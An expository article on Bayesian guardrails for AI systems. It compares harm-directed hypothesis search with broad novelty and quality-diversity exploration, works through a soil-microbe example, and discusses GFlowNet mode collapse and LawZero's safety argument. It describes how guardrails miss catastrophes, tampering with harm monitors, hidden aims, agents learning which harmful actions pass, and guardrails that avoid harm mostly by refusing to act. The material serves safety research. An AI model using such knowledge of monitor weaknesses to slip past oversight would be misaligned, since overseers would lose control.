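# Searching for catastrophes by a definition of harm or by wide exploration

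## How a Bayesian guardrail can miss a catastrophe

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check between an AI system and the world. It estimates the probability that an action proposed by the system would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A Bayesian guardrail makes this estimate by weighing many rival accounts of how the world works, whereas most AI systems in effect rely on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* because nobody can test an AI system beforehand on every input it may meet, so some checking has to happen while it runs. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this line of work, has since founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that is developing such a guardrail as part of a larger system called Scientist AI.

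No computer can go through every possible account of the world, so the guardrail depends on a search for the accounts that matter. Harm-directed search favors accounts under which harm, by a stated definition, is likely. Broad exploration favors accounts unlike those it has already found and leaves assessing harm until afterwards. Which search is the better use of effort depends on how a guardrail misses a catastrophe.

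### Hypotheses, and the trouble with averaging them

A hypothesis, or theory, is a candidate account of how the world works, definite enough to assign probabilities to what people will observe. Its prior is the probability it has before any data come in. Priors usually favour simplicity: Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests one proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of the hypothesis in bits, so that each extra bit halves the prior. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that in fact arrived. Multiply the two, divide by the sum of the same product over all hypotheses, and the result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

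P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) ÷ Σ P(h′) × P(D | h′)

The posterior can stay spread across several hypotheses for a long time, because the data may fit all of them. Ordinary training tends to settle on one and ignore the rest, and Bengio thinks this is how systems come to make confident errors about things that matter.

The 2024 paper represents harm as a variable H, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Each hypothesis supplies its own probability that H = 1, given the action and its context, but the definition of harm has to come from outside the hypothesis. In the paper's example, the hypothesis gives probabilities for the states the action may lead to, and a separate function rates how harmful each state is. This function is the harm predicate, the stated definition of harm, and it may be a yes-or-no test or a score between 0 and 1. The predicate can therefore rate a harmful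 outcome as harmless even when the hypothesis forecasts that outcome perfectly.

The most obvious guardrail averages the harm probabilities under all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and compares the result with the threshold. Bengio and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a committee whose members have theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts gives each member an equal vote, which works if the correct member is in the majority, but if that member alone expects disaster, the others' low estimates outweigh the warning. The committee can be sure that its estimate is no lower than the correct one only if it uses the highest estimate of any member. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the paper's formal bounds rest on a hypothesis that is both cautious and plausible.

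To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a guardrail must judge the release of a new soil microbe, and its harm predicate is "many people die as a direct result". The posterior probability of each hypothesis and the harm score under it are as follows.

| Hypothesis about the microbe | Posterior | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It poisons people | 0.004 | 0.9 |
| 2. It slowly ruins harvests | 0.003 | 0.01 |
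| 3. It gives one firm irreversible control of food | 0.002 | 0 |
| All others together | 0.991 | 0.0001 each |

The weighted average is about 0.0037, nearly all of it from hypothesis 1. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 approves the release, even though the probability of mass death is 0.9 if hypothesis 1 is correct.

A defender of averaging can reply that 0.0037 is the right probability for someone who does not know which hypothesis is true, and that the threshold was set too high. A 1 in 270 chance of mass death is a large risk, and a threshold of 0.001 would have blocked the microbe. The only experiment in the 2024 paper gives this reply some support. An agent played a ten-armed gambling machine that exploded whenever a payout exceeded a limit. Over 10,000 rounds, the averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was low but allowed many when the threshold was higher.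 However, the agent had at most 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to weigh every one. Outside such games, the guardrail can average only over the hypotheses that have been found.

### What 200 draws leave out

Instead of weighing every hypothesis, a system usually draws some at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior, and averages over the draws. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this in LawZero's current design. A neural network called the Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over a small set of explanatory statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. The system withholds its answer when the predicted odds of harm from giving it exceed those from staying silent by more than a set margin.

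Suppose the guardrail in the microbe case takes 200 independent draws from the exact posterior. Each draw misses hypothesis 1 with probability 0.996, so all 200 miss it with probability 0.996^200, or about 0.45. The probability is 0.997^200, or about 0.55, for hypothesis 2 and 0.998^200, or about 0.67, for hypothesis 3. About one run in six misses all three.

If a run doesn't draw hypothesis 1, the estimate is roughly 0.0001, a thirty-seventh of the true average, and the guardrail lets the microbe through even at the strict threshold of 0.001. A single draw of hypothesis 1 raises the estimate to about 0.0046. The strict threshold therefore fails in 45 per cent of runs when the guardrail has to sample, although it seemed sufficient when the average included every hypothesis.

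A miss of this kind is due to chance, and taking more draws makes it less likely. About 750 draws are enough to include hypothesis 1 with probability 0.95, and about 1,500 are enough for hypothesis 3. But these figures assume that the draws come from the exact posterior, and nobody has a sampler that can provide such draws for hypotheses about the world at large.

### Amortized samplers

Researchers can approximate the posterior with an amortized sampler, a neural network that learns to produce hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. A well-known kind is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio et al., 2021) introduced it with molecule design in mind. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule from atoms or a hypothesis from statements, and a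 reward function scores the finished object. The process is like water flowing through pipes from an empty starting point, through junctions that represent half-built objects, to the finished objects. Training adjusts the flows until as much water leaves each junction as enters it and the outflow at each finished object equals its reward. If the sampler then picks each next piece in proportion to the flow through the matching pipe, it produces each object with probability proportional to its reward. When the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the samples follow the posterior without anyone having to compute the enormous sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

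A GFlowNet is called "amortized" because it does its searching once, during training. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes sampling after that as "a single but trained generative pass". Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method, moves from one hypothesis to a neighbouring one, explores mostly near where it started, and has to begin again for each new question. During training, a GFlowNet builds an object, measures the mismatch between inflow and outflow along the route it took, and corrects its estimates. The proof that the samples follow the reward requires the flows to balance everywhere, but training corrects them only on the routes it visits.

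### Three kinds of error, and the one that sampling cannot show

Bengio sorts the errors of such a network into three kinds. The network may have the right hypotheses but slightly inaccurate probabilities. It may have spurious modes, which are hypotheses that the data do not support. Or it may have missing modes, which are plausible hypotheses to which it gives almost no probability.

He worries least about inaccurate probabilities, since developers can measure the training error, train further, and leave a margin around the estimate. He is also fairly relaxed about spurious modes, because they cause false alarms but leave the correct hypothesis on the list, and a developer can draw a suspect hypothesis from the network and check it against the data. This reasoning works better for a guardrail that relies on the most alarming hypothesis than for one that averages, because probabilities must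 add up to one and many spurious harmless hypotheses would reduce the weight of the dangerous ones. He calls missing modes "the really serious danger" because they lead the guardrail to report with confidence that there is no danger.

For any hypothesis a developer already has, they can multiply prior by likelihood, compare the result with the network's estimate, and correct the difference. This would work just as well for a missing mode if somebody supplied it, but the hypotheses come from the network, which hardly ever produces one to which it assigns almost no probability. Suppose that in the microbe case a trained network gives hypothesis 1 a probability of one in a million, where the exact posterior gives 0.004. Two hundred draws would miss it with probability 0.9998, and a million draws would still miss it more than a third of the time. The hypotheses that are drawn would look sensible.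 The rest of the system provides no independent check, because in Bengio's scheme the same network both proposes actions and checks them, so a hypothesis missing from one task is missing from the other.

Networks fall into this condition naturally when they learn from their own samples. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) contains a minimal example, in which a sampler moves along a row of states numbered from 0 to N and can stop at any of them. The reward is high at the two ends and low everywhere between. If an untrained network stops half the time at each state, it reaches state 20 about once in a million attempts. Meanwhile, it repeatedly collects the high reward at state 0 and learns to stop there even more often.

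*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, describes the general problem. The expected number of draws needed to reach a mode grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way to it, so larger batches barely help, and the extra draws land in modes that the network has already found. The training loss can also appear to have converged while the flows are badly out of balance at modes that no draw has visited. In a genome-design task with 1,024 optima, 64 networks that pooled their training updates found 20 per cent of the optima, while the paper's method for spreading out the search found 39 per cent. These figures come from a benchmark under a fixed budget and do not transfer to hypotheses about soil, but they suggest that missing modes is not a rare accident.

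The effective sample size, a common statistical check on a sampler, can be nearly perfect even when the sampler misses most of its target. It weights each draw by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampler, and is near 1 when the weights are all alike. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) tested a sampler that exactly reproduced one of a target's eight separate clusters. The effective sample size was about 0.99, although the sampler missed 87 per cent of the target. The weights were alike because the ratio of the two probabilities is constant within that cluster. A sampler that covered the whole target less accurately would have scored lower.

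Xu's title is nonetheless optimistic, with some reason. A separate search, which starts from scattered points that the sampler did not choose and climbs to the nearest peak, estimated the missing share to within 0.001 using 2.7 per cent as much computation as training. It worked on smooth mathematical landscapes, which have slopes to climb, but a hypothesis in words has no obvious equivalent. Such probes can provide evidence of a gap, but Xu proves that no finite number of them can certify that nothing is missing.

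### Search, recognition and representation

A guardrail can miss a catastrophe because its sampler missed a mode, but it can also miss one when the sampler works perfectly. It helps to separate three gaps.

The search gap consists of dangerous hypotheses that the system could express and would recognise as harmful, but never generated. Hypothesis 1 is in this gap in 45 per cent of runs with the exact posterior, and in practically all runs with the faulty network. This is the only gap that more searching can close. Drawing more samples is enough when a sound sampler missed the hypothesis by chance, but a missing mode requires hypotheses from another source, or training that makes the network explore regions it would not otherwise visit.

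The recognition gap contains hypotheses, such as 2 and 3, that the system generated but whose outcomes the harm predicate does not count as harm. Ruined harvests kill people through hunger, years later, so the word "direct" in the predicate excludes nearly all of those deaths. A firm could have irreversible control of food without killing anyone. Even if both hypotheses turned up in every run, they would together add only 0.00003 to the average, and the guardrail would still approve the microbe. Searching can put such hypotheses on a list where a human reader might notice them, but it cannot change their scores.

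Better handling of language might help. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list translating a verbal definition of harm into a usable variable as an open problem, and propose spreading probability over several readings of the wording. Famine counts under a loose reading of "direct", so including that reading raises the score of hypothesis 2. The score of hypothesis 3 doesn't rise, because no reasonable reading of "many people die" covers a monopoly.

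The representation gap contains dangers that no hypothesis in the system's language can express. The microbe might disrupt a soil process for which the language has no terms, and then no hypothesis would describe the danger, however many the system drew. The probabilities would not reveal the omission, because the posterior sums to one over whatever hypotheses are in the set. The bounds in the 2024 paper assume that the true theory has a prior above zero. If the true theory is missing from the set, and the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data. Such a theory can still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

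Bengio's early proposal would, in principle, have nearly closed this gap. It let hypotheses be computer programs of any length, which should include any explanation a human could conceive. But the space of such programs is so large that the difficulty becomes a search gap. LawZero's present design uses statements in natural language, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may have beliefs it cannot express in such statements. Their safety theorem addresses a different danger, a predictor that has acquired hidden aims during training. They exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information for even the exact posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly.

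## The case for searching toward a specified harm

When a guardrail samples from the whole posterior, nearly all its draws land on hypotheses that cannot change its decision. Of 200 draws in the microbe example, about 198 land on hypotheses under which the release is almost certainly harmless, and on average fewer than one lands on the hypothesis that the microbe poisons people. Those 198 draws might be useful to an ecologist, but the guardrail only has to decide whether to block the release, and one plausible hypothesis that predicts mass death can be reason enough to block it.

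Searching only for danger may also allow smaller hypotheses. A theory that explained all the available data would usually be too large to compute with, so Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a guardrail might use partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. For example, a story in which the microbe poisons people needs to include a toxin and a route into food or water, but it can leave out ocean currents. The 2024 paper left the mathematics of such partial theories as an open problem.

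### Bengio's 2024 proposal

Bengio set out the search in February 2024. For a proposed action a in context c, with data D, the guardrail looks for a hypothesis h such that

P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

The left-hand side is the probability that h is true and harm follows, which equals the posterior of h multiplied by its harm score. If the search finds such a hypothesis, the guardrail rejects the action. Bengio compares this to a person who thinks of a worst-case scenario, hesitates, and perhaps takes a slower, safer route.

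The poison hypothesis has a joint probability of 0.004 × 0.9 = 0.0036. The joint probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to the average harm probability, so the average can't be lower than any one of them. Finding the poison hypothesis therefore shows that the average is at least 0.0036, which is enough for the guardrail to block the microbe at the strict threshold of 0.001 without estimating anything else. With 200 ordinary draws, the guardrail blocked the microbe in only 55 per cent of runs.

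A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. A thousand hypotheses with a joint probability of 0.00001 each would add up to an average of 0.01, yet a search for one hypothesis above 0.001 would find nothing. Bengio hoped for heuristics good enough to make an empty result reassuring, but thought a proof would be better still. Branch and bound is a method that divides the hypotheses into groups, calculates a ceiling on the joint probability within each group, and discards every group whose ceiling is below the threshold. If it discards them all, no hypothesis exceeds the threshold. Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple proposed to explore this method. It is difficult to calculate a useful ceiling for hypotheses that nobody has examined one by one.

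### Bounds on the true probability of harm

A joint probability includes doubt about whether the hypothesis is true, so it understates the danger if the hypothesis is true. The joint probability for the poison hypothesis is 0.0036, but the probability of harm is 0.9 if that hypothesis is correct. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore use the joint probability only to choose a hypothesis, then take the probability of harm under that hypothesis as their estimate. For the microbe, this rule chooses the poison hypothesis and gives an estimate of 0.9, so the guardrail blocks the release even at the looser threshold of 0.01.

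Proposition 3.3 in their paper gives conditions under which the estimate, after enough data, is never lower than the probability of harm under the true theory. The conditions are that the data are independent draws from one fixed source, the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, no two theories on the list make identical predictions, and every theory comes with a probability of harm. This holds because enough data make the true theory the most probable one. The chosen theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger than the true theory's, its harm probability can be no smaller.

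The proposition does not specify how much data is enough. By the time the true theory permanently leads all the others, its posterior is also approaching 1 and the plain average is becoming accurate too, so the guarantee applies when it is least useful to a guardrail. If the poison hypothesis were true, its posterior of 0.004 would mean that the data were far from sufficient. The rule would still block the microbe, but the proposition would not be the reason to trust the rule.

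Independent data are also unrealistic for an agent whose own actions affect what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 does not assume independence. It relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the posterior of the true theory has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05, for example, a true theory with a prior of 0.1 has at least a 95 per cent chance of never dropping below 0.005. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to push the true theory below this bound, and a guardrail can keep every theory that stays above it.

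To build such a shortlist, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and adds up the posteriors from the highest down. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every moment, so the highest harm probability given by any theory on the shortlist is at least the true one.

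This guarantee can require a very long shortlist. Under Bengio's suggested prior of 2^−L, a true theory 20 bits long, which is less than three typed characters, has a prior of about one in a million. With δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 0.00000005, and the shortlist could contain about 20 million theories. Bengio and colleagues concede that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior.

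A search toward harm is most useful here because the guardrail needs only the most alarming theory on the shortlist, and a search that favours plausible theories with high harm probabilities moves toward that theory. The paper suggests drawing theories at a low "temperature", a setting that exaggerates the differences between candidates so that the sampler concentrates on the best ones.

The shortlist also helps when a harm signal might become unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the monitoring equipment records harm. The two make the same predictions while the equipment works, so no amount of data from that period can separate them. If somebody tampers with the equipment, the data favour the theory about recordings, because the data come from the equipment. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist until the first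 failure. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

### What caution cost in the exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tried both rules on their ten-armed gambling machine. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and the machine has a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values. An arm's average payout is the number of positions where its features and the hidden list both have a "yes". The agent sees the features, learns about the hidden list from the payouts, and favours arms it expects to pay well. The researchers set the explosion limit at the average payout they expected from the best arm, so the highest-paying arms are the most dangerous. This represents cases where profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds its threshold. An episode lasts up to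 25 pulls, but ends early if the guardrail forbids all ten arms.

For comparison, one guardrail cheats by using the true risk. The results over 10,000 episodes were as follows.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk (cheating) | Near zero at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | The reference for the others |
| Average over the posterior | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally below the cheating guardrail |
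| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few | Low, since it forbids almost everything |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more | Similar to averaging, sometimes less |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut it short |

Knowing the true risk does not protect an agent that accepts high risks. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

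The cautious rules did not clearly beat averaging with a low threshold, and they prevented deaths mostly by refusing to act. A further 10,000 episodes, with random pulls and no explosions or refusals, gave a more worrying result. At large values of α, the shortlist estimate was usually too low for pulls with a true risk of 0.5. Across all pulls, it was at least as high as the true risk more often than Proposition 4.5 guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous pulls. With 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

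Guardrails can do more than allow or refuse. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) considers a predictor that returns a set of harm probabilities instead of a single number. The guardrail uses the highest probability to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. Deferring might recover some of what the bandit guardrails lost by refusing, but only if someone is available to make the decision.

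The experiment tests how to use dangerous hypotheses once they are available. It required no search, and it defined harm unambiguously as a payout over the limit.

### How conditioning on harm changes the draws

When listing every hypothesis is impossible, a system can search toward harm by sampling from the posterior on the assumption that harm occurs. Bengio proposed training a neural network to do this. The probability of a hypothesis given harm is its joint probability with harm, divided by the total probability of harm:

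P(h | harm, D) = P(h | D) × s(h) ÷ s̄

Here s(h) is the harm score under hypothesis h, and s̄ is the average score over the posterior (0.00373 for the microbe). Conditioning on harm therefore multiplies each hypothesis's share by s(h)/s̄.

| Hypothesis about the microbe | Ordinary share | Multiplied by | Share given harm | Missed by 200 ordinary draws | Missed by 200 draws given harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
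| 1. It poisons people | 0.004 | 241 | 0.965 | 0.45 | Almost never |
| 2. It slowly ruins harvests | 0.003 | 2.7 | 0.008 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 3. It gives one firm irreversible control of food | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | Always |
| All others together | 0.991 | 0.027 | 0.027 | – | – |

The poison hypothesis goes from 0.4 per cent of the draws to 97 per cent. Two draws now have a 0.999 probability of including it, while the ordinary posterior would need almost 1,700 draws to reach the same probability.

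The harvest hypothesis also gains, although its harm score is only 0.01. A hypothesis gains whenever its score is above average, and the average here is very low because most hypotheses predict no catastrophe. A score of 0.01 is nearly three times that average. A definition of harm can therefore favour hypotheses that its author never had in mind, because even a low score can be above average. Experiments would have to show how often this happens with real definitions.

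The harvest hypothesis would gain much more without competition from the poison hypothesis, which accounts for nearly all of the average score. If the search sets the poison hypothesis aside after finding it and continues, the average falls to about 0.00013, and the harvest hypothesis makes up 23 per cent of the remaining draws. The probability of finding it within ten more draws would then be 0.93.

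No such adjustment helps with the monopoly hypothesis. Its score is zero, so it can never appear among draws that assume harm. The directed search is therefore worse for this danger than ordinary sampling, which would have found it in a third of runs.

Draws from a search toward a specified harm over-represent danger, so the system cannot simply average them. Importance weighting can correct for this, but it can also add a lot of noise. The draws are therefore more useful for finding hypotheses than for estimating the overall risk.

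Finding a hypothesis does not guarantee that the guardrail will act on it. Suppose a toxicity trial rules out poison. The harvest hypothesis then turns up in nearly every run, but its harm score is still 0.01. The average score of about 0.00013 is below even the strict threshold, so an averaging guardrail approves the release. The rule from Proposition 3.3 would choose the harvest hypothesis and return 0.01, as long as no harmless hypothesis had a posterior above about 0.3. That score would block the microbe at a threshold of 0.001 but not at 0.01.

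### When the sampler lacks the dangerous hypothesis

All these gains assume that the sampler starts from the exact posterior. Sampling toward harm helps much less with a network like the faulty one described earlier, which gave the poison hypothesis a probability of one in a million instead of 0.004.

In theory, the formula would let even this network find the poison hypothesis. The average harm score is only 0.00013 because the hypothesis contributes little to it. Conditioning therefore multiplies the hypothesis's probability of one in a million by almost 7,000, and 200 draws would find it in three runs out of four. But the system also needs a way to sample from the conditional distribution. If it drew from the ordinary sampler and kept each hypothesis with a probability equal to its harm score, it would need about 1.1 million draws, on average, to keep the poison hypothesis once. The network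 could instead be trained to produce hypotheses given harm directly, but it would learn from the hypotheses that came up in training, and this one hardly ever did. Bengio concedes that a mode missing from the network's general posterior is also missing from its posterior given harm.

A search toward harm can avoid this problem by ignoring the network's probabilities. It can take a candidate from any source and score it directly:

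score = prior × likelihood × harm score

A hypothesis that the network almost never generates still gets its full score if another source supplies it. The search can rank candidates without computing the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, because that sum is the same for all of them.

Both rules from the 2024 paper can work with such scores because the denominator cancels in each comparison. Proposition 3.3 compares products that share the same denominator, and Proposition 4.5 compares one posterior with a running total of posteriors. If the search has missed some of the more probable theories, the running total is too small and the shortlist admits other candidates too easily, which errs on the side of caution.

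Such a search might start from a known hypothesis, change one statement at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. One change could turn a hypothesis about a harmless by-product into one about a toxin, which would raise its harm score. Selecting for high scores will also favor candidates that an imperfect scorer wrongly rates as plausible or harmful.

Bengio suggests drawing the candidates from a second, more exploratory sampler and from the theories that people have already written down. Written theories have an advantage under a prior that favours short descriptions, because a system can specify a published theory by its reference. Picking one work out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits, whereas spelling out a new theory could take thousands. Bengio expects that a system that read the whole scientific literature and dropped the theories that conflict with the data could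 come close to guaranteeing that it misses only what humans have also missed. This is a substantial assurance for poisons, which people have studied for centuries, but a weaker one for a danger without precedent.

Bengio adds in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior, even with the same data. Such a guardrail could therefore improve as computing power grows, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe more computing power increases the danger.

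### The designer's definition of harm in the 2026 safety argument

LawZero's current design also begins with a stated harm. In the 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues, the designer specifies an event H in ordinary language, for example that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. They regard the choice of H as a moral one that humans should make. The guardrail compares the log-odds of H if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. Log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of H.

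A comparison of this kind is sensitive to rare harms. Suppose someone asks the system whether to release the microbe, and the probability of mass death is 0.0037 if it says yes and 0.0001 if it says nothing. Both probabilities are below a threshold of 0.01, but saying yes raises the odds 37-fold, or by 3.6 in log-odds, so any margin below 3.6 would block that answer.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their definition of harm, H, can be imperfect because of where the design uses it. They do not claim that designers will define harm correctly, and they say that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. If developers reward a system in training for avoiding harm as H defines it, the system may learn to do harm that H leaves out. The Predictor's training contains no reward for the consequences of its answers,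 and H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, so training does not push the Predictor to exploit flaws in H. Spreading probability over several readings of H's wording also helps when the definition is imperfect.

This answers the worry about training well, but it applies to fewer cases than the word "imperfect" might suggest. An agent that proposes actions for the guardrail to check may still learn which harmful actions get through, and the paper leaves the safety of such agents to later work.

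The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with permanent silence. The chance is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error before training starts, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

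Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

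A missing hypothesis does not fit this argument well. The argument sets aside harms that a single mistake is likely to cause, but one wrong approval is enough to release the microbe. Mistakes due to a missing hypothesis are also correlated. A network that has no hypothesis about toxins in soil microbes would misjudge every question about them in the same direction, even without a hidden aim.

The paper comes closest to directing effort toward harm in Requirement 5.17. The training loss is a weighted average of the Predictor's errors on many questions, and the requirement reserves a minimum share of the weight for the questions about H that the guardrail will ask. Otherwise the Predictor could do well on average while being badly wrong about harm. If the overall loss is 0.001 and safety questions have 1 per cent of the weight, the average loss on those questions could be as high as 0.1. With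 20 per cent of the weight, the maximum falls to 0.005. The weights must also treat alike any future outcomes that the prior cannot tell apart, so that the emphasis on harm does not become a preference for one outcome over another.

Giving more weight to the right questions does not supply the hypotheses needed to answer them. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior probability of H to correct the Predictor, so training has to rely partly on statements the Explainer proposes. The Explainer looks for statements relevant to the question, which for a question about H should include ways H might come about. This is in effect a search toward harm, and it has the same weakness as sampling given harm. If the Explainer never proposes that the microbe is poisonous, repeating the question will not supply that hypothesis.

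Even a Predictor that matched the exact posterior might not be safe. Bengio and colleagues add a separate condition that, when the guardrail uses the exact posterior, the whole series of released answers must raise the log-odds of H by no more than the limit. Designers have to check or assume this for each H, because small increases can accumulate. If each answer raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the increases added up, 50 answers would multiply the odds of harm by about 148.

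The exact posterior may also miss the relevant hazards, and the paper's theorems do not settle whether it does. If no field trial of a similar microbe has lasted long enough for harvests to fail, the exact posterior may assign harvest failure a very low probability, and a perfect search toward harm would produce the same estimate.

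## The case for exploring widely and judging harm afterwards

A search limited to outcomes involving mass death can never find the possibility that the microbe gives one firm irreversible control of food. A designer who had thought of that danger could have added it to the definition of harm, but the search would still miss any danger the definition left out. Broad exploration avoids this problem by applying the definition only after the search.

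Searching without a definition of harm may even help to find harms that the definition covers, because aiming for a target can steer a search away from it.

### How a target can mislead a search

A directed search that keeps only changes that raise its score misses the best candidate if the route to it passes through lower-scoring ones. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches by mutating and selecting candidates, call such a score deceptive.

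Suppose the microbe kills people only if three things are true: it spreads on the wind, it passes genes to bacteria in the human gut, and those genes make a toxin there. Each statement added to a hypothesis divides its prior by eight and leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. The harm score stays at 0.0001 until the third statement raises it to 0.9. The product of prior, likelihood and harm score therefore falls to an eighth of its starting value, then to a sixty-fourth, and then rises to almost 18 times that starting value. A search that accepts only improvements never adds the first statement. One that accepts temporary losses might reach the third, but the product falls further before it rises if the harm depends on a longer chain of statements.

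According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps to identify good early steps. Some evidence comes from the website Picbreeder, where visitors chose the images they liked from 15 at a time, a program bred variations on their choices, and later visitors could continue from images that earlier ones had published. A chain of users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations, though nobody was aiming for one. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that the same algorithm failed to reproduce the skull in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each when the finished image was its target. The early images presumably looked nothing like a skull, so scoring them by resemblance would not have favoured them. But the visitors chose images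 by their own taste, so their success is not evidence that an automatic search with no target would have found the skull.

A search can steadily improve its score and still produce something its designer didn't want. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues compare such experiments to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally. A search for hypotheses that satisfy a definition of harm may likewise return odd cases that fit its wording without involving the danger its author had in mind.

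### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) removed the objective from the search. Its method, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for being different from those found earlier.

The experimenter first chooses a descriptor, which is a short list of features that summarises what a candidate does. In the maze experiments, each candidate is a neural network that steers a simulated robot, and its descriptor is usually the robot's final position. The search runs a population of such networks, notes where each robot ends up, and gives each network a novelty score:

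ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] ÷ k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k finds nearest to x, so the score is the mean distance from x to them. Networks with high scores are more likely to become parents of the next networks. A find whose score exceeds a threshold also enters a permanent archive, so that the search is not rewarded for returning to places it has already visited.

For the microbe, a descriptor might give each hypothesis two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how soon the effects appear and one for how far they spread. Suppose the archive holds hypotheses at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (8, 2), and k is 3. A new hypothesis at (2, 2) has a novelty score of about 1.1, while one at (8, 9) scores about 9.0. The search would breed from the second, whether or not anybody considers it harmful. If the archive held nothing similar, the search would also breed from the hypothesis that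 the microbe spreads on the wind, so it could take the first step that the directed search rejected.

The search differs from going through every candidate in turn because it counts all candidates with the same descriptor as one result. For example, thousands of different networks drive the robot into the same corner and so count once, and thousands of wordings of the poison hypothesis would also share a descriptor.

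The mazes contain dead ends that are close to the goal in a straight line, so a search that rewards closeness to the goal produces many robots stuck behind a wall. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than such a search, both in the mazes and in a task where a two-legged robot had to walk. Woolley and Stanley later repeated the maze experiments, with 30 runs per method and at most 250,000 trials per run. The table gives the average number of trials before a robot reached the goal.

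| What the search rewards | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Novelty | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Progress along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

The bottom row supports the other side. When the experimenters knew the correct route and rewarded progress along it, the directed search did about as well as novelty search, so its earlier failure on the hard maze was due to a bad target. Designers may be able to write a good target for a poison, since toxicologists know the usual routes from soil to food to people, but they have no route to reward for a danger that nobody has identified.

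### Keeping the best find of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving on a candidate it has already found. If its first hypothesis about rapid effects on people is far-fetched, a more plausible one with the same descriptor scores no higher for novelty. Quality-diversity search corrects this by dividing the range of descriptors into a grid of cells and keeping the best candidate found so far in each. MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this kind, picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, and works out which cell the result belongs to. The new candidate takes the cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse one.

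For the microbe, the grid might have five rows for what it affects first (people, crops, wildlife, water or markets) and ten columns for how long the effect takes. "Better" could mean a higher product of prior and likelihood. The grid would then hold at most 50 hypotheses, each the most plausible of its kind. The poison hypothesis would compete only with other hypotheses about rapid effects on people, not with the harmless hypotheses elsewhere in the grid, which make up most of the posterior.

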